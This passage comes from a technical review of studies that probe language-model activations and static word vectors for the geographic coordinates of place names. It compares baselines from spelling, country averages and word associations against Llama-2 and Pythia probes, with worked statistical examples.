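Godey and colleagues measured how probe accuracy varies with model size, using 39,504 of Gurnee and Tegmark's places and the question "Where is X in the world?" They tested six model families that process text from left to right (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, GPT-Neo, mGPT and Llama-2) and five that process it in both directions (BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, DeBERTa-v3 and XLM-R). The probes' R² rose consistently with model size in both groups, and even very small models gave a recognisable map of the world.

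Performance did not depend on size alone. BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times as large. The multilingual models mGPT and XLM-R did worse than others of their size, although their training text should cover more of the world. Perhaps mentions of a city in Thai or Arabic do little to improve a model's representation of the city's English name, which the dataset uses.

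The amount of training text matters too, because more text means more mentions of every place. Gurnee and Tegmark also probed Pythia models and found them much less accurate than Llama-2. They suspected this was because Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion. Comparisons between families therefore mix the effects of model size and place-name frequency. Pythia models of all sizes were trained on the same text, so the improvement with size within that family must come from the models or the probes.

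The probes could contribute to larger models' higher accuracy, because larger models have longer vectors, which give a probe more weights. To rule this out, Godey and colleagues joined each vector to a copy of itself, and accuracy fell slightly. But with two copies of every activation, the best probe gives each copy half of the original weight. The predictions stay the same and the penalty falls from λ‖W‖² to λ‖W‖²/2, so duplicating the vector is equivalent to halving λ. The check therefore shows that duplicate numbers don't help, but a longer list of different numbers still might. Reducing every model's vectors to the same number of components, as Barenholtz did with 300, would be a stricter test.

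In the Pythia family, the average squared error fell on every continent as the models grew, but the gap between continents did not shrink significantly. For the model with a billion parameters, the error was lowest at the latitudes of Europe and North America and high in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Godey and colleagues summarised the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

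Gini = Σ |x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>| / (N × Σ x<sub>i</sub>)

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the average squared error in country or continent i, N is the number of countries or continents, and the sum in the numerator counts each pair once. A value of 0 means the average error is the same in all of them. The coefficient rose with model size, and Godey and colleagues concluded that larger models are more geographically biased.

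However, the Gini coefficient measures inequality in proportion to the total error. Suppose two regions have squared errors of 100 and 300 with a small model, and 50 and 250 with a large one. Both errors fall by 50, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The result therefore means that the best-covered regions improve fastest relative to their starting error, not that any region gets worse.

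Some of the regional gap may also come from the probe. Its predictions are pulled towards the average training position, which increases the error more for places in Chile or New Zealand because they are far from most places on the list. The break in longitude at the 180° line adds to the error in the Pacific.

To test the role of frequency directly, Godey and colleagues searched for country names in 3.5 million samples of The Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models. They found 15 million matches, covering 98% of the countries in the dataset. Probes were more accurate for places in frequently mentioned countries, but the correlation was mild, and it was not significant for the smallest model. A place's population did not correlate with the probes' error. Probes were less accurate for places farther south, and this correlation slowly weakened as the models grew.

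These counts are of country names, because place names that are also ordinary words, such as Fully, would distort a count of place names. Every place in Norway is therefore assigned the same frequency, and the count can't show whether the probe locates Oslo better than a Norwegian village. The effect of frequency is also hard to separate from that of anything else that varies by country, such as wealth or language, because Godey and colleagues correlated each factor with the error separately. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues found a strong relation with frequency when they tested what models write, in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*. Models give too low a probability to some countries, mostly those that the training text rarely mentions.

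### Distorted distances between cities

Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues looked for regional differences in ten models without training a probe, using about 4,900 cities of more than 100,000 people. BERT's fixed vocabulary contains the words that were most frequent when its developers built it, so a city with its own entry must have been mentioned often. London and Paris have entries, but Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, doesn't. The table compares this measure with two others: how often a model names the right country for a city, and the R² between cosine distance and distance on the ground for pairs of the largest cities on each continent.

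| Continent | Cities | In BERT's vocabulary | Country correct, BERT | Country correct, Llama-2-7B | Distance R², Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 639 | 34% | 21% | 72% | 0.07 |
| South America | 477 | 5% | 33% | 72% | 0.06 |
| Europe | 896 | 23% | 37% | 71% | 0.15 |
| Africa | 582 | 5% | 19% | 69% | 0.06 |
| Asia | 2,289 | 5% | 53% | 79% | 0.15 |
| Oceania | 30 | 60% | 33% | 97% | 0.04 |

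Decoupes and colleagues conclude that models like BERT contain the most knowledge about the countries that their training text covers best. The pattern is less clear by continent. Asia has one of the lowest shares of cities in BERT's vocabulary but by far the best score for naming a city's country, perhaps because so many of its cities are in China or India that the country is easy to guess. North America has a high share but a low score, which Decoupes and colleagues attribute to shared names. Without context, the models place American cities called Paris, Rome or Athens in Europe. Counting mentions would have the same problem, because most mentions of Athens do not refer to the city in Georgia.

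Llama-2's scores are much more even, between 69% and 79% on every continent except Oceania, which has only 30 cities on the list. By this coarse measure, a larger model nearly closes the gap between continents. But larger models don't always score higher. Given a capital city, the small BERT named the right country 58% of the time, and the first release of Mistral-7B only 51%.

The distances in the last column match real ones poorly on every continent, as one would expect of raw cosines. GeoLM is a version of BERT trained further on sentences generated from the OpenStreetMap database, which name places together with their neighbours. Its R² was 0.37 for Europe and 0.32 for Asia, compared with 0.25 and 0.09 for BERT, so putting neighbouring names together in the training text apparently makes the distances more realistic. Yet GeoLM didn't name the right country for any city. When asked to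 fill in the country, it often produced words like "archived" and "Metacritic". The distances between a model's vectors can thus be fairly maplike even when the model can't express any of that geography in its answers.

Decoupes and colleagues also calculated a distortion index, which compares how far a country's three largest cities are from other cities in the model and on the ground:

GDI = (1 + D<sub>sem</sub>) / (1 + D<sub>geo</sub>)

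D<sub>sem</sub> is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), and D<sub>geo</sub> is the distance on the ground, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For BERT, the average was 1.11 in Europe, 1.09 in Africa and 0.88 in Oceania. Decoupes and colleagues inferred that, in the model's vectors, African cities are abnormally far from the rest of the world and cities in Oceania abnormally close.

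The formula would give a similar result for a model that encoded no geography. Suppose every pair of cities has a cosine distance of 0.3. If the average ground distance is 0.3 for European cities and 0.6 for cities in Oceania, the index is 1.00 for Europe and 0.81 for Oceania. In all eight models for which Decoupes and colleagues give averages, the value for Oceania was 0.78 to 0.81 times the value for Europe. The index therefore seems to measure mainly how remote Oceania is.

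Their remaining measure counts how many of the five cities with the most similar vectors to a given city are in the same country. The share is high in China, Western Europe and North America and low in Africa, where cities' vectors tend to be closer to those of Western cities than to those of their neighbours. Decoupes and colleagues suggest that African cities rarely appear together in text and more often appear with foreign ones. If so, low frequency moves these cities towards the wrong neighbours as well as making their positions less precise. But the measure puts countries with few large cities at a disadvantage, because a city in a country with only three cities on the list can have at most two matches out of five.

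### Matching, adjusting and frequency bands

A worked example with invented numbers shows how a researcher could separate frequency from region. A probe locates 100 places in Europe and 100 in Africa, with these average errors:

| | Often mentioned | Rarely mentioned | All places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 80 places, 300 km | 20 places, 900 km | 420 km |
| Africa | 20 places, 400 km | 80 places, 1,000 km | 880 km |

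The overall averages suggest that the probe is 460 km worse in Africa. There are three ways to take frequency into account:

- Report the error by frequency band. Within each band, the gap between Africa and Europe is only 100 km.
- Match the places. With 20 often mentioned and 20 rarely mentioned places from each continent, the averages are 600 km for Europe and 700 km for Africa.
- Add frequency as a predictor. A regression of the error on both factors gives: error = 300 + 600 × (rarely mentioned) + 100 × (in Africa).

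In all three, 360 km of the gap comes from frequency and 100 km from something else, but their results can differ with real data. For example, the African places that are mentioned often may be mostly capitals, and matching them with ordinary European towns would introduce a new difference.

To test whether frequency is a clue to location, a researcher can predict the coordinates from the number of mentions alone. If the logarithm of that number gives an R² of 0.10 for latitude, and adding the activations raises it to 0.90, then the activations explain a further 80% of the variance in latitude.

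None of the place-name probing studies described so far matched places by frequency or adjusted for it in this way. Gurnee and Tegmark's minimum of 5,000 page views removes the most obscure places, but the rest still range from villages to world capitals. Page views could also define the frequency bands. Each count belongs to a single place, which avoids the problem of ambiguous names, but the counts reflect the interests of English Wikipedia readers.

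### What the letters alone predict

Spelling is easier to test because a researcher can predict coordinates from the names without a language model. Garg (2026) did this for Gurnee and Tegmark's places in *How High Is 0.6?*, as part of a general method for interpreting probe scores.

The method compares a score with two reference points. Let T be the property to predict, here a coordinate, I the full input to the model, and O some simple part or description of that input. Then

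floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is the variance of the true coordinates, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains among places with the same O. If knowing O cuts the variance to 40% of its original value, the floor is 0.6. It is the best R² that any method could get from O, just as the ceiling is the best that any method could get from the whole input. The difference between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

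U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe with an R² of 0.9, a floor of 0.6 and a ceiling of 1 has a U of (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.75. A probe can also score below the floor, which makes U negative. Only the part of a score above the floor is evidence that the activations contain something beyond O.

Garg described each place name by counting its sequences of two, three and four characters. "York" contains "Yo", "or", "rk", "Yor", "ork" and "York". In principle these sequences identify the name, and someone who knew every town on Earth could look up its coordinates, so Garg's floor is a practical one. It is the R² that a regression on these counts reaches when it learns about spelling only from the probe's own training places. Any R² a probe achieves above this floor comes from what the language model learned about places from its training text.

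Garg tried ridge regression, two versions of gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) and a small neural network. He chose the best of them on part of the training data and scored it once on the test places. The names were exactly the strings that Llama-2 had received, including forms like "Iowa's Dallas County", and the split into training and test places was also the original one. As a check on his own code, he repeated the New York probe for Llama-2-7B and got an R² of 0.218, compared with the published 0.219. The results for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models were as follows:

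| Places | Floor from spelling (95% interval) | Probe R², 7B | Probe R², 70B | U, 7B | U, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 (0.44–0.48) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 (0.29–0.37) | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |

For the world and the United States, spelling accounts for between half and two-thirds of the raw R². The probes recover 63% to 77% of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained, so most of it reflects information that the model has added. In Barenholtz's test of Llama-2-7B, the last fragment of the name alone gave an R² of about 0.5. Letters from the whole name are enough to raise that to 0.61, so only the rise from 0.61 to 0.88 needs knowledge from the training text.

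In New York City, the probe on the smaller model scores below the spelling baseline, and the probe on the larger model scores within that baseline's margin of error. Garg suggests that names in the city's list share borough names and numbers. "Bronx" narrows down a location considerably, and so does a street number in Manhattan, where the numbers rise from south to north. Gurnee and Tegmark saw the larger model's better score as a step towards maps of single cities. It could equally come from better use of the borough names and numbers, which would also explain why the probes did hardly better than chance on boroughs left out of their training.

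The values of U are approximate. No one can estimate the ceiling for place names, because predicting a town's location from its name takes knowledge of the world, so Garg set it to 1, which can only make a positive U too low. The floor may also be too low, since a better method of predicting location from spelling could raise it, and that makes U too high. In the example with an R² of 0.9, U would rise from 0.75 to 0.86 if the true ceiling were 0.95, and fall from 0.75 to 0.67 if the floor were 0.7.

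A score at the floor doesn't prove that the activations contain only spelling. They may have lost some spelling information and gained some geographic information, leaving the score unchanged. A researcher could test this by giving one probe both the letters and the activations. If the two together reached 0.5 in New York, the activations would have to contain information that the letters lack. Garg applied such a combined probe to synthetic data rather than to place names.

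A high U also doesn't show that the model has a map. The predictor given only each place's country has an R² of 0.96 on the world data and so a U of about 0.90, which is higher than that of any Llama-2 probe. Garg's method rules out spelling as the main explanation for the world map, but not the other two explanations, knowledge of countries and shared regional vocabulary.

The number of tokens in a name can also affect a map, even without a trained probe. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) examines how Google's Gemma 2 2B represents US states. The strongest pattern in the model's vectors separated states with two-token names, like West Virginia, New York and North Dakota, from the others, so the paper's plots leave it out. A probe could use the number of tokens as a weak clue to longitude, because seven of the ten states with two-word names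 are in the East.

Garg gives only averages over all places, but the data already exist for a sharper test using individual places. A guess based on spelling alone would tend to put San Francisco among Spanish-speaking cities and Baton Rouge in France. If the Llama-2 probes are accurate for the places where spelling is most misleading, they must be using something other than spelling.

### Shuffled coordinates, other scripts and invented names

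A probe with enough weights might predict its labels accurately even if they were meaningless. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task in 2019, in which the researcher trains the same probe on random labels. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses this check on models that process images and text, and defines selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. Low selectivity means that much of the probe's accuracy comes from its own flexibility.

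*Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026) applies the check to models trained on satellite images, with environmental data as the labels. Probes on a model trained with the DINO method did much better on the real data than on shuffled data. The difference was slight for two other models, trained with MAE and MoCo.

Researchers have rarely run this control on place names. Liétard and colleagues' probes passed it, with errors well below those for shuffled coordinates. No one seems to have published a comparable result for the Llama-2 probes, but it would probably add little because each place is in the data only once. A probe that had memorised random coordinates for its training places could not predict those of the test places.

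A probe that relied only on spelling would still pass the test, because shuffling breaks the link between a name's coordinates and everything else about it, including its country, frequency and spelling. Shuffling coordinates within each country would be more useful, because it keeps the country correct and makes only the position inside it random. If a probe trained on these coordinates ordered the real towns within a country as well as the original probe does, the original probe would have learned nothing about positions within countries. None of the studies of place names has reported this version of the test.

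Names in another script would provide a strong test of whether a probe relies on spelling. A researcher could train a probe on English names and test it on the Russian names of other places, written in Cyrillic. "Мюнхен" shares no letters with "Munich", so a probe could not locate it using letter patterns learned from English names. The test places must differ from the training places, because otherwise the probe could succeed by recognising a translated name. A probe that passed this test could still be relying on the model's knowledge of countries, which the model may well represent in the same way for both languages.

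Existing work only partly controls for the language of a place's name. Decoupes and Guille asked about French towns in both French and English, but a name like "La Rochelle" is spelled the same in both, so their results concern the language of the question, not of the name. Godey and colleagues included multilingual models, as did Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, but both groups gave those models English names.

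Invented names would show how far a model relies on spelling when it has no other information about a place. "Wexthorpe" looks like the name of a village in the English Midlands, but no text mentions it, so if a probe places it there, the activations contain a location inferred from spelling. The model might still have learned where real places are, just as a person who knows exactly where Scunthorpe is would also guess that Wexthorpe is in England. Running the probe on real villages would help test this. If it were no more accurate for them than spelling alone would allow, the model would probably be inferring their locations from spelling too.

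No one appears to have given a large pretrained model like Llama-2 made-up place names and mapped the results. The nearest experiment so far, in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), instead tests whether a small model with 256-dimensional vectors fits new places into the map it already has. The experiment adds cities from an invented region called Atlantis, which have coordinates, to the real ones. It then uses linear probes trained only on the real cities to locate the Atlantis cities. A large error indicates that the model has stored the new cities in a different part of its activation space from the old ones.

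## Repeating the Llama-2 experiment with fixed word vectors

The words used around place names could explain more of the Llama-2 map than spelling does. Text about Norwegian towns mentions fjords, kroner and Oslo, while text about Malaysian towns mentions monsoons, ringgit and Kuala Lumpur. A reader commenting on jacob_drori's post about the globe in Llama-3 suspected that very simple models would give a similar result, because nearby place names are statistically associated.

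Barenholtz tested this by repeating Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment with static word vectors in place of Llama-2's activations. He kept their set of world places, their training and test split, and their ridge regression probe. Earlier comparisons of static vectors with transformers, such as the one by Liétard and colleagues, had used far fewer places and much smaller models.

### A vector for every name, without a language model

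The comparison uses three sets of static vectors: Word2Vec, its later relative fastText, and GloVe. Unlike Word2Vec, GloVe starts from a table of counts. If X<sub>ij</sub> is the number of times word j occurs near word i, GloVe's training looks for vectors w and v and constants b and c such that

w<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> + c<sub>j</sub> ≈ log X<sub>ij</sub>

Words that occur near the same other words end up with similar vectors. Google's *Embeddings*, a page for software developers, explains that most embeddings suit only the task they were trained for, but that those trained to predict a word's context are useful more generally. Training to predict context does not reward getting a city's position right.

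Most place names have several words, so Barenholtz averaged their vectors. If a toy vector for "lake" is (2, 0) and one for "Victoria" is (0, 4), then "Lake Victoria" gets (1, 2). The average ignores word order and includes unrelated uses of each word. "Victoria", for example, has a single vector that also reflects its use for an Australian state, a Canadian city and a British queen. Some names contain no word that has a vector, so GloVe covered only 85% of the places, Word2Vec 88% and fastText 92%.

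These averages are a control because they involve no processing of the name. Llama-2 can combine "Lake" and "Victoria" and retrieve what it has learned about a lake in East Africa, whereas a static vector is simply looked up in a table. A probe's accuracy on the averages must therefore come from associations between single words. If Llama-2 does better, the difference must come from something else, which could still be a richer set of associations.

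### Accuracy on the same places

Averaged over latitude and longitude, R² was 0.50 for GloVe, 0.56 for Word2Vec and 0.59 for fastText, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. The fixed vectors' scores are 56% to 67% of Llama's. None beats the 0.61 that Garg's regression got from spelling alone on almost the same places. Spelling and word vectors probably carry some of the same information, since "San" is both a sequence of letters and a word that often appears near Spanish ones. A regression on both would be a stricter control than either alone.

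Barenholtz also used vectors for places instead of words. They come from Wikipedia2Vec, a method that learns a separate vector for each Wikipedia article along with the usual word vectors. The article on Lake Victoria has its own vector, which the queen and the Australian state don't affect. Such vectors exist for 89% of the places. Here are the results for places that have one (the two columns may differ by a few places):

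| Representation | R², latitude and longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | about 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² and close most of the R² gap between GloVe and Llama-2. Barenholtz calls this result an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of a probe's accuracy once it is clear which place a name refers to.

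The median errors in the last column are less favourable to static vectors. Half of the entity vectors' predictions are off by more than 2,448 km, about the distance from London to Athens, while Pythia's median error is half that. This is possible because R² depends on squared errors, so a few very bad predictions count heavily. Suppose one probe is wrong by 10 degrees for each of five places, and another is wrong by 2 degrees for four of them and 22 for the fifth. The squared errors add up to 500 in both cases, but the median error is 10 degrees for the first probe and 2 for the second. Pythia's errors seem to follow the second pattern. Ambiguous names, which aren't a problem for entity vectors, may cause some of the worst ones. But for a typical place, Pythia contains considerably more information about location than the entity vectors, and Llama-2 contains more still.

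Barenholtz acknowledges that the entity vectors also have advantages over the transformer, so he doesn't treat them as a fair competitor to it. Each vector is already assigned to a specific place, which a language model has to infer from the name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the list of places. In its standard form, Wikipedia2Vec learns from the links between articles too, so its vectors may reflect more than which words occur together.

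Places with an entity vector are easier for every method. On these places, Llama-2 scored 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 on the rest. GloVe's scores fell from 0.48 to 0.34 for latitude and from 0.55 to 0.28 for longitude. The scores in the table are therefore higher than each method's scores on the full list, but the ranking is the same.

Most of Llama-2's lead over GloVe must come from how its later layers process a name. When Barenholtz reduced the activations to 300 components, the length of a GloVe vector, the probe lost little accuracy, so the lead doesn't come mainly from having more numbers per name. He also averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in a name, before any layer had processed them. These averages still gave less accurate predictions than the later layers did, so combining the tokens doesn't explain most of the lead either.

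### A predictor that knows only the country

Barenholtz's country-average predictor puts each test place at the average position of the training places in its country. On the world list, it reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude.

These scores follow from how places are spread over the Earth. The variance of a coordinate splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between country averages + average variance within countries

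Differences between countries account for about 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude, because most countries are small compared with the world. Perfect predictions would therefore raise R² by only 0.04 and 0.03 over predictions that use each country's average coordinates. Llama-2-7B has an R² of about 0.88, which is 0.12 short of a perfect score and three times the shortfall of the country averages in latitude.

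A high R² on the world list therefore mostly measures how well a probe gets countries right. It can't confirm that the model represents positions within countries, nor can it rule this out, because an accurate map would also have the countries in the right places. The predictor shows how little knowing the position within a country could add to the score, but it isn't by itself a rival explanation, since it receives the true country and Llama-2 receives only a name.

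### The order of places within a country

To measure how well the predictions tracked location within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true coordinates and from the predictions, then correlated what was left. Suppose a probe puts Turin at 43° N, Rome at 44° N and Palermo at 42° N, while their true latitudes are about 45, 42 and 38. After subtracting the averages, the true values are 3.3, 0.3 and −3.7 and the predicted ones are 0, 1 and −1. The correlation, r, is 0.57. Putting Rome north of Turin lowers r, but squeezing Italy into two degrees of latitude does not.

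This correlation was only 0.06 for latitude and 0.05 for longitude with GloVe, 0.20 and 0.12 with Pythia, and 0.35 and 0.23 with Llama-2-7B. Llama-2's predictions therefore account for about 12% of the north–south variation within countries and 5% of the east–west variation (the squared correlations). Barenholtz concludes that the transformers' advantage is mostly in choosing the right country, a coarse sorting that better word associations should improve, and that every representation orders places within countries poorly.

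However, Llama-2 does better than GloVe even here, and the way the probe is trained hides part of what Llama-2's activations contain. Ridge regression minimises the total squared error, and nearly all of the variance to be explained is between countries. The fitted weights will therefore usually put Italy closer to its true position, even if that scrambles the towns inside it.

Barenholtz's own supplementary analysis shows the size of this effect. He first predicted each activation from the place's country alone, which gives roughly the average activation for that country. He subtracted this prediction from the activations and trained a new probe on the remainder. As a comparison, he then also removed whatever else the GloVe vectors could predict, or a random part of the remaining activations with the same variance. The table gives the correlations within countries:

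| Activations used | Pythia-2.8B, latitude and longitude | Llama-2-7B, latitude and longitude |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 and 0.12 | 0.35 and 0.23 |
| Without country | 0.47 and 0.49 | 0.55 and 0.53 |
| Without country and GloVe information | 0.37 and 0.34 | 0.46 and 0.39 |
| Without country and a random part | 0.46 and 0.49 | 0.54 and 0.52 |

The probe ordered places within countries much better after the country averages were subtracted. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Llama-2 represents only a place's country. If Llama-2 represented only the country, the subtraction would leave nothing related to location, and the correlations would be close to zero.

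R² for the world map fell to 0.01 in the same test, which is consistent with the correlation of 0.55. The square of 0.55 is 0.30, so the new probe accounts for about 30% of the variation in latitude within countries. That variation is only 4% of the total, and 30% of 4% is about 0.01, so R² alone doesn't show how much the probe captures within countries.

Removing what GloVe contributes lowered Llama-2's correlation more than removing a random part did, by 0.07 for latitude (95% interval 0.03 to 0.13) and by 0.12 for longitude (0.04 to 0.17). The GloVe vectors must therefore also contain some order within countries, although the ordinary GloVe probe barely detects it. But measured by squared correlations, most of Llama-2's order in latitude and more than half of its order in longitude remain after the removal, and simple word associations of the kind GloVe records don't account for what remains.

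Richer associations might explain the correlation. Removing the country leaves the state in names like "Iowa's Dallas County", and a model that had only learned which state each county belongs to could put many American places in roughly the right order. The correlation also pools all countries, and the largest ones have the most influence because their places lie farthest from the national average. Repeating the test without the names that mention a region, and separately for small countries, would show how much these two problems matter.

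Gurnee and Tegmark's results for the United States also suggest that a worldwide probe understates what the model has learned within countries. A probe trained only on American places, where country membership cannot help, reached an R² of 0.80 with Llama-2-7B. But state membership could account for a good part of that score, as country membership does for the worldwide score. Testing a state-average predictor and static vectors on the same places would show how much.

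### Leaving out a whole continent

Gurnee and Tegmark had left out one country at a time and found that their probes still placed it in roughly the right direction. Barenholtz removed whole continents from the probe's training data, which deprives the probe of most neighbouring countries as well. He trained a probe on four continents, had it locate the places on the fifth, and repeated this until he had left out each of them once. The table gives median errors in degrees, first for latitude and then for longitude:

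| Continent left out | GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 and 32.9 | 17.5 and 25.8 | 19.5 and 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 and 141.9 | 18.9 and 142.3 | 26.6 and 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 and 76.9 | 9.0 and 63.2 | 6.5 and 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 and 38.7 | 39.7 and 26.0 | 34.4 and 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 and 168.2 | 45.4 and 181.0 | 54.4 and 147.8 |
| None (random split) | 12 and 34 | 5 and 13 | 3 and 8 |

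With Europe left out, the typical error in latitude for Llama-2 is 34 degrees, the difference between Paris and Dakar. For Oceania, the errors in longitude are 148 to 181 degrees westward, which would put Sydney (151° E) somewhere between western Europe and the middle of the Atlantic. A probe might put Australia there if it had learned from Britain and North America where English-speaking places are.

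Across all five continents, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2, and −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe. All these scores are worse than guessing the average of all the places, but that average includes places on the held-out continent, which aren't used to fit the probe. Suppose three continents have equally many places, all at −90 degrees longitude on the first, 0 on the second and 90 on the third. The best guess for the western continent from the other two is their average, 45 degrees east, which is wrong by 135 degrees. The error is equally large for the eastern continent and zero for the middle one. The mean squared error is therefore 12,150, and the variance of the true longitudes is 5,400, so R² is 1 − 12,150/5,400, or −1.25.

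A probe that had learned nothing useful would therefore score well below zero. A rough calculation, using the real number of places on each continent and typical longitudes for them, puts that score at about −0.7. Llama-2's longitude score of −0.64 is close to this, so its probe did fail, but the activations did not mislead it. Both transformers did somewhat better than GloVe, but neither could be used to locate an unseen continent.

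### Why a missing country is easier than a missing continent

A probe can succeed on held-out countries and fail on held-out continents because predicting locations in a held-out country mostly requires interpolation. Suppose the probe's training data leave out Italy, but the probe has learned from other countries that an "Alpine" feature goes with latitudes around 47° N and a "Mediterranean" feature with latitudes around 38° N. If an Italian town has both features at half strength, the probe puts it at 42.5° N, not far from Florence. The probe needs no direction for Italy, and its prediction is the same whether the two features stand for positions or only for words like "ski" and "olive".

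When the Americas are left out, the training data contain hardly any places at American longitudes except some Pacific islands. The probe must extrapolate far west of Europe and Africa, or rely on features that American places share with distant ones, such as English or Spanish vocabulary. When Oceania is left out, the training data still include Indonesia and other Asian neighbours of Australia, but these help little if Australian places share more vocabulary with Britain and North America.

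The failure is strong evidence against the simplest kind of internal map, in which Llama-2 has one direction for latitude and one for longitude that work the same way everywhere. A probe could learn such directions from four continents and apply them to the fifth. The failure is weaker evidence against the mesh of reference points that Gurnee and Tegmark proposed. If the model represents Melbourne as a combination of Australian reference points, a probe trained without Australia never learns where those points are, so it will misplace Melbourne even if the model correctly represents where Australian cities are relative to one another.

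A test that allowed for this would keep a few Australian cities in the probe's training data, enough to fix the continent's position and orientation, and measure how accurately the probe places the others. If the model had only shared vocabulary to go on, the probe might place each city in the right state but no more precisely than that. If the model had a regional map, the probe might recover most of it from those few cities.

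### Which words carry the location

If shared vocabulary produces the static map, particular words should account for it. Barenholtz looked for words whose closeness to place names varies with the places' coordinates. British spellings are among the words that track longitude, which makes sense because Britain, India, Australia and New Zealand all lie east of the United States. A probe can gain accuracy from this pattern even though longitude doesn't determine spelling. The same pattern would lead the probe to place the Falkland Islands on the wrong side of the Atlantic, because people there write British English.

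Barenholtz then removed whole groups of words. For the 68 country names, for example, he found the 20 directions along which their GloVe vectors vary most, deleted those directions from the vector of every place, and trained a new probe. He did the same with 200 sets of random words that matched the country names in number and frequency:

| Words removed | Loss of R², latitude (random words) | Loss of R², longitude (random words) |
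|---|---|---|
| Country names | 0.095 (0.032) | 0.091 (0.055) |
| Regions and continents | 0.053 (0.022) | 0.037 (0.032) |
| Climate and weather | 0.019 (0.008) | 0.004 (0.008) |
| Culture and language | 0.019 (0.020) | 0.017 (0.029) |
| North, south and similar words | 0.013 (0.007) | 0.005 (0.013) |

Country names matter most, as one would expect if the vectors mainly sort places by country. Climate words matter for latitude but not for longitude, which is also expected. But even the largest loss leaves about four-fifths of GloVe's score, so the geographic information does not depend on any short list of words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), who studied mathematically why word vectors have such geometry, also found that it persists after large changes to the word counts.

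In the first version of Barenholtz's paper, from March 2026, removing directions had a much larger effect. That version used 272 cities, for which GloVe reached an R² of 0.71 for latitude. Removing the directions for country names lowered R² by 0.41, and removing those for six groups of words at once left it at 0.27, while removing equally many random directions lowered it by only 0.05. The revised version of 6 October 2026 replaces those cities with Gurnee and Tegmark's places. With 33,500 places instead of 272, a probe can probably use other directions that carry the same information when the obvious ones are missing. Comparing with matched sets of real words is also a harder test than removing random directions.

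In the small set of 272 cities, linear regression recovered average temperature from the static vectors but found little or nothing for elevation, population and income per person. Cities with vectors close to "dengue" and "tropical" tended to be hot, while those close to "skiing" tended to be cold. So linear regression doesn't extract just any fact about a city, although the set is too small to show that the vectors lack the other facts.

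### Associations or a map

The revised paper claims only that decoding accuracy and success on held-out places can't distinguish a representation of the world from word associations. Barenholtz states that language models may have internal models of the world, and that his comparisons can't settle whether the language models' advantage comes from better associations or from something different in kind. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, and he recommends running the same baseline against larger ones. His results also don't show whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Testing that requires experiments that change the activations. Barenholtz goes much further in an essay, *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*. According to its summary, a language model stores "no facts, no model of the world", but the geographic results don't establish that.

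The success of static vectors could also support the opposite conclusion. If word counts alone place cities in roughly the right part of the world, they may already contain a crude map, and a language model may contain a better one. On this view, "association" and "map" are not alternatives, since a sufficiently detailed set of associations between places would fix their relative positions. The disagreement is then about how precise and consistent those positions are. The order that remains within countries after removing GloVe's contribution favours the map, while the confusion over missing continents favours associations.

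*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* argues that co-occurrence alone doesn't explain the coordinates it decodes, but it fine-tunes models on locations supplied as input. This method can show how a model organises locations it receives, but not what Llama-2 learned from ordinary text.

Barenholtz proposes testing places whose word associations suggest the wrong location. French Guiana would be a good case, since it lies between Suriname and Brazil but text about it mentions euros, prefects and the European Union. A probe on GloVe vectors should place its towns too close to France. If a probe on a language model, trained on data that leave out French Guiana, places them in South America, the model has at least learned which associations to discount.

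## Why word counts alone can produce a map

Word2Vec and GloVe learn only from how often words occur near each other, yet a probe can recover the rough coordinates of places from their vectors. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that the distance between two places determines how strongly they are associated in text, and work out what the vectors must look like as a result.

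### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts are a poor measure of association, because a frequent word occurs near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the actual frequency of a pair with the frequency expected by chance:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

P(i) is the share of words in the text that are word i, and P(i, j) is the share of nearby word pairs that consist of i and j. If one word in 10,000 is "Oslo" and one in 50,000 is "Bergen", and the two are unrelated, one nearby pair in 500 million would be Oslo and Bergen. If the real figure is one in 5 million, the pair is 100 times as common as it would be by chance, and its PMI is log 100, or 4.6. Unrelated words have a PMI of zero. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) points out that "costa" and "rica" have a very high PMI because they rarely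 appear apart.

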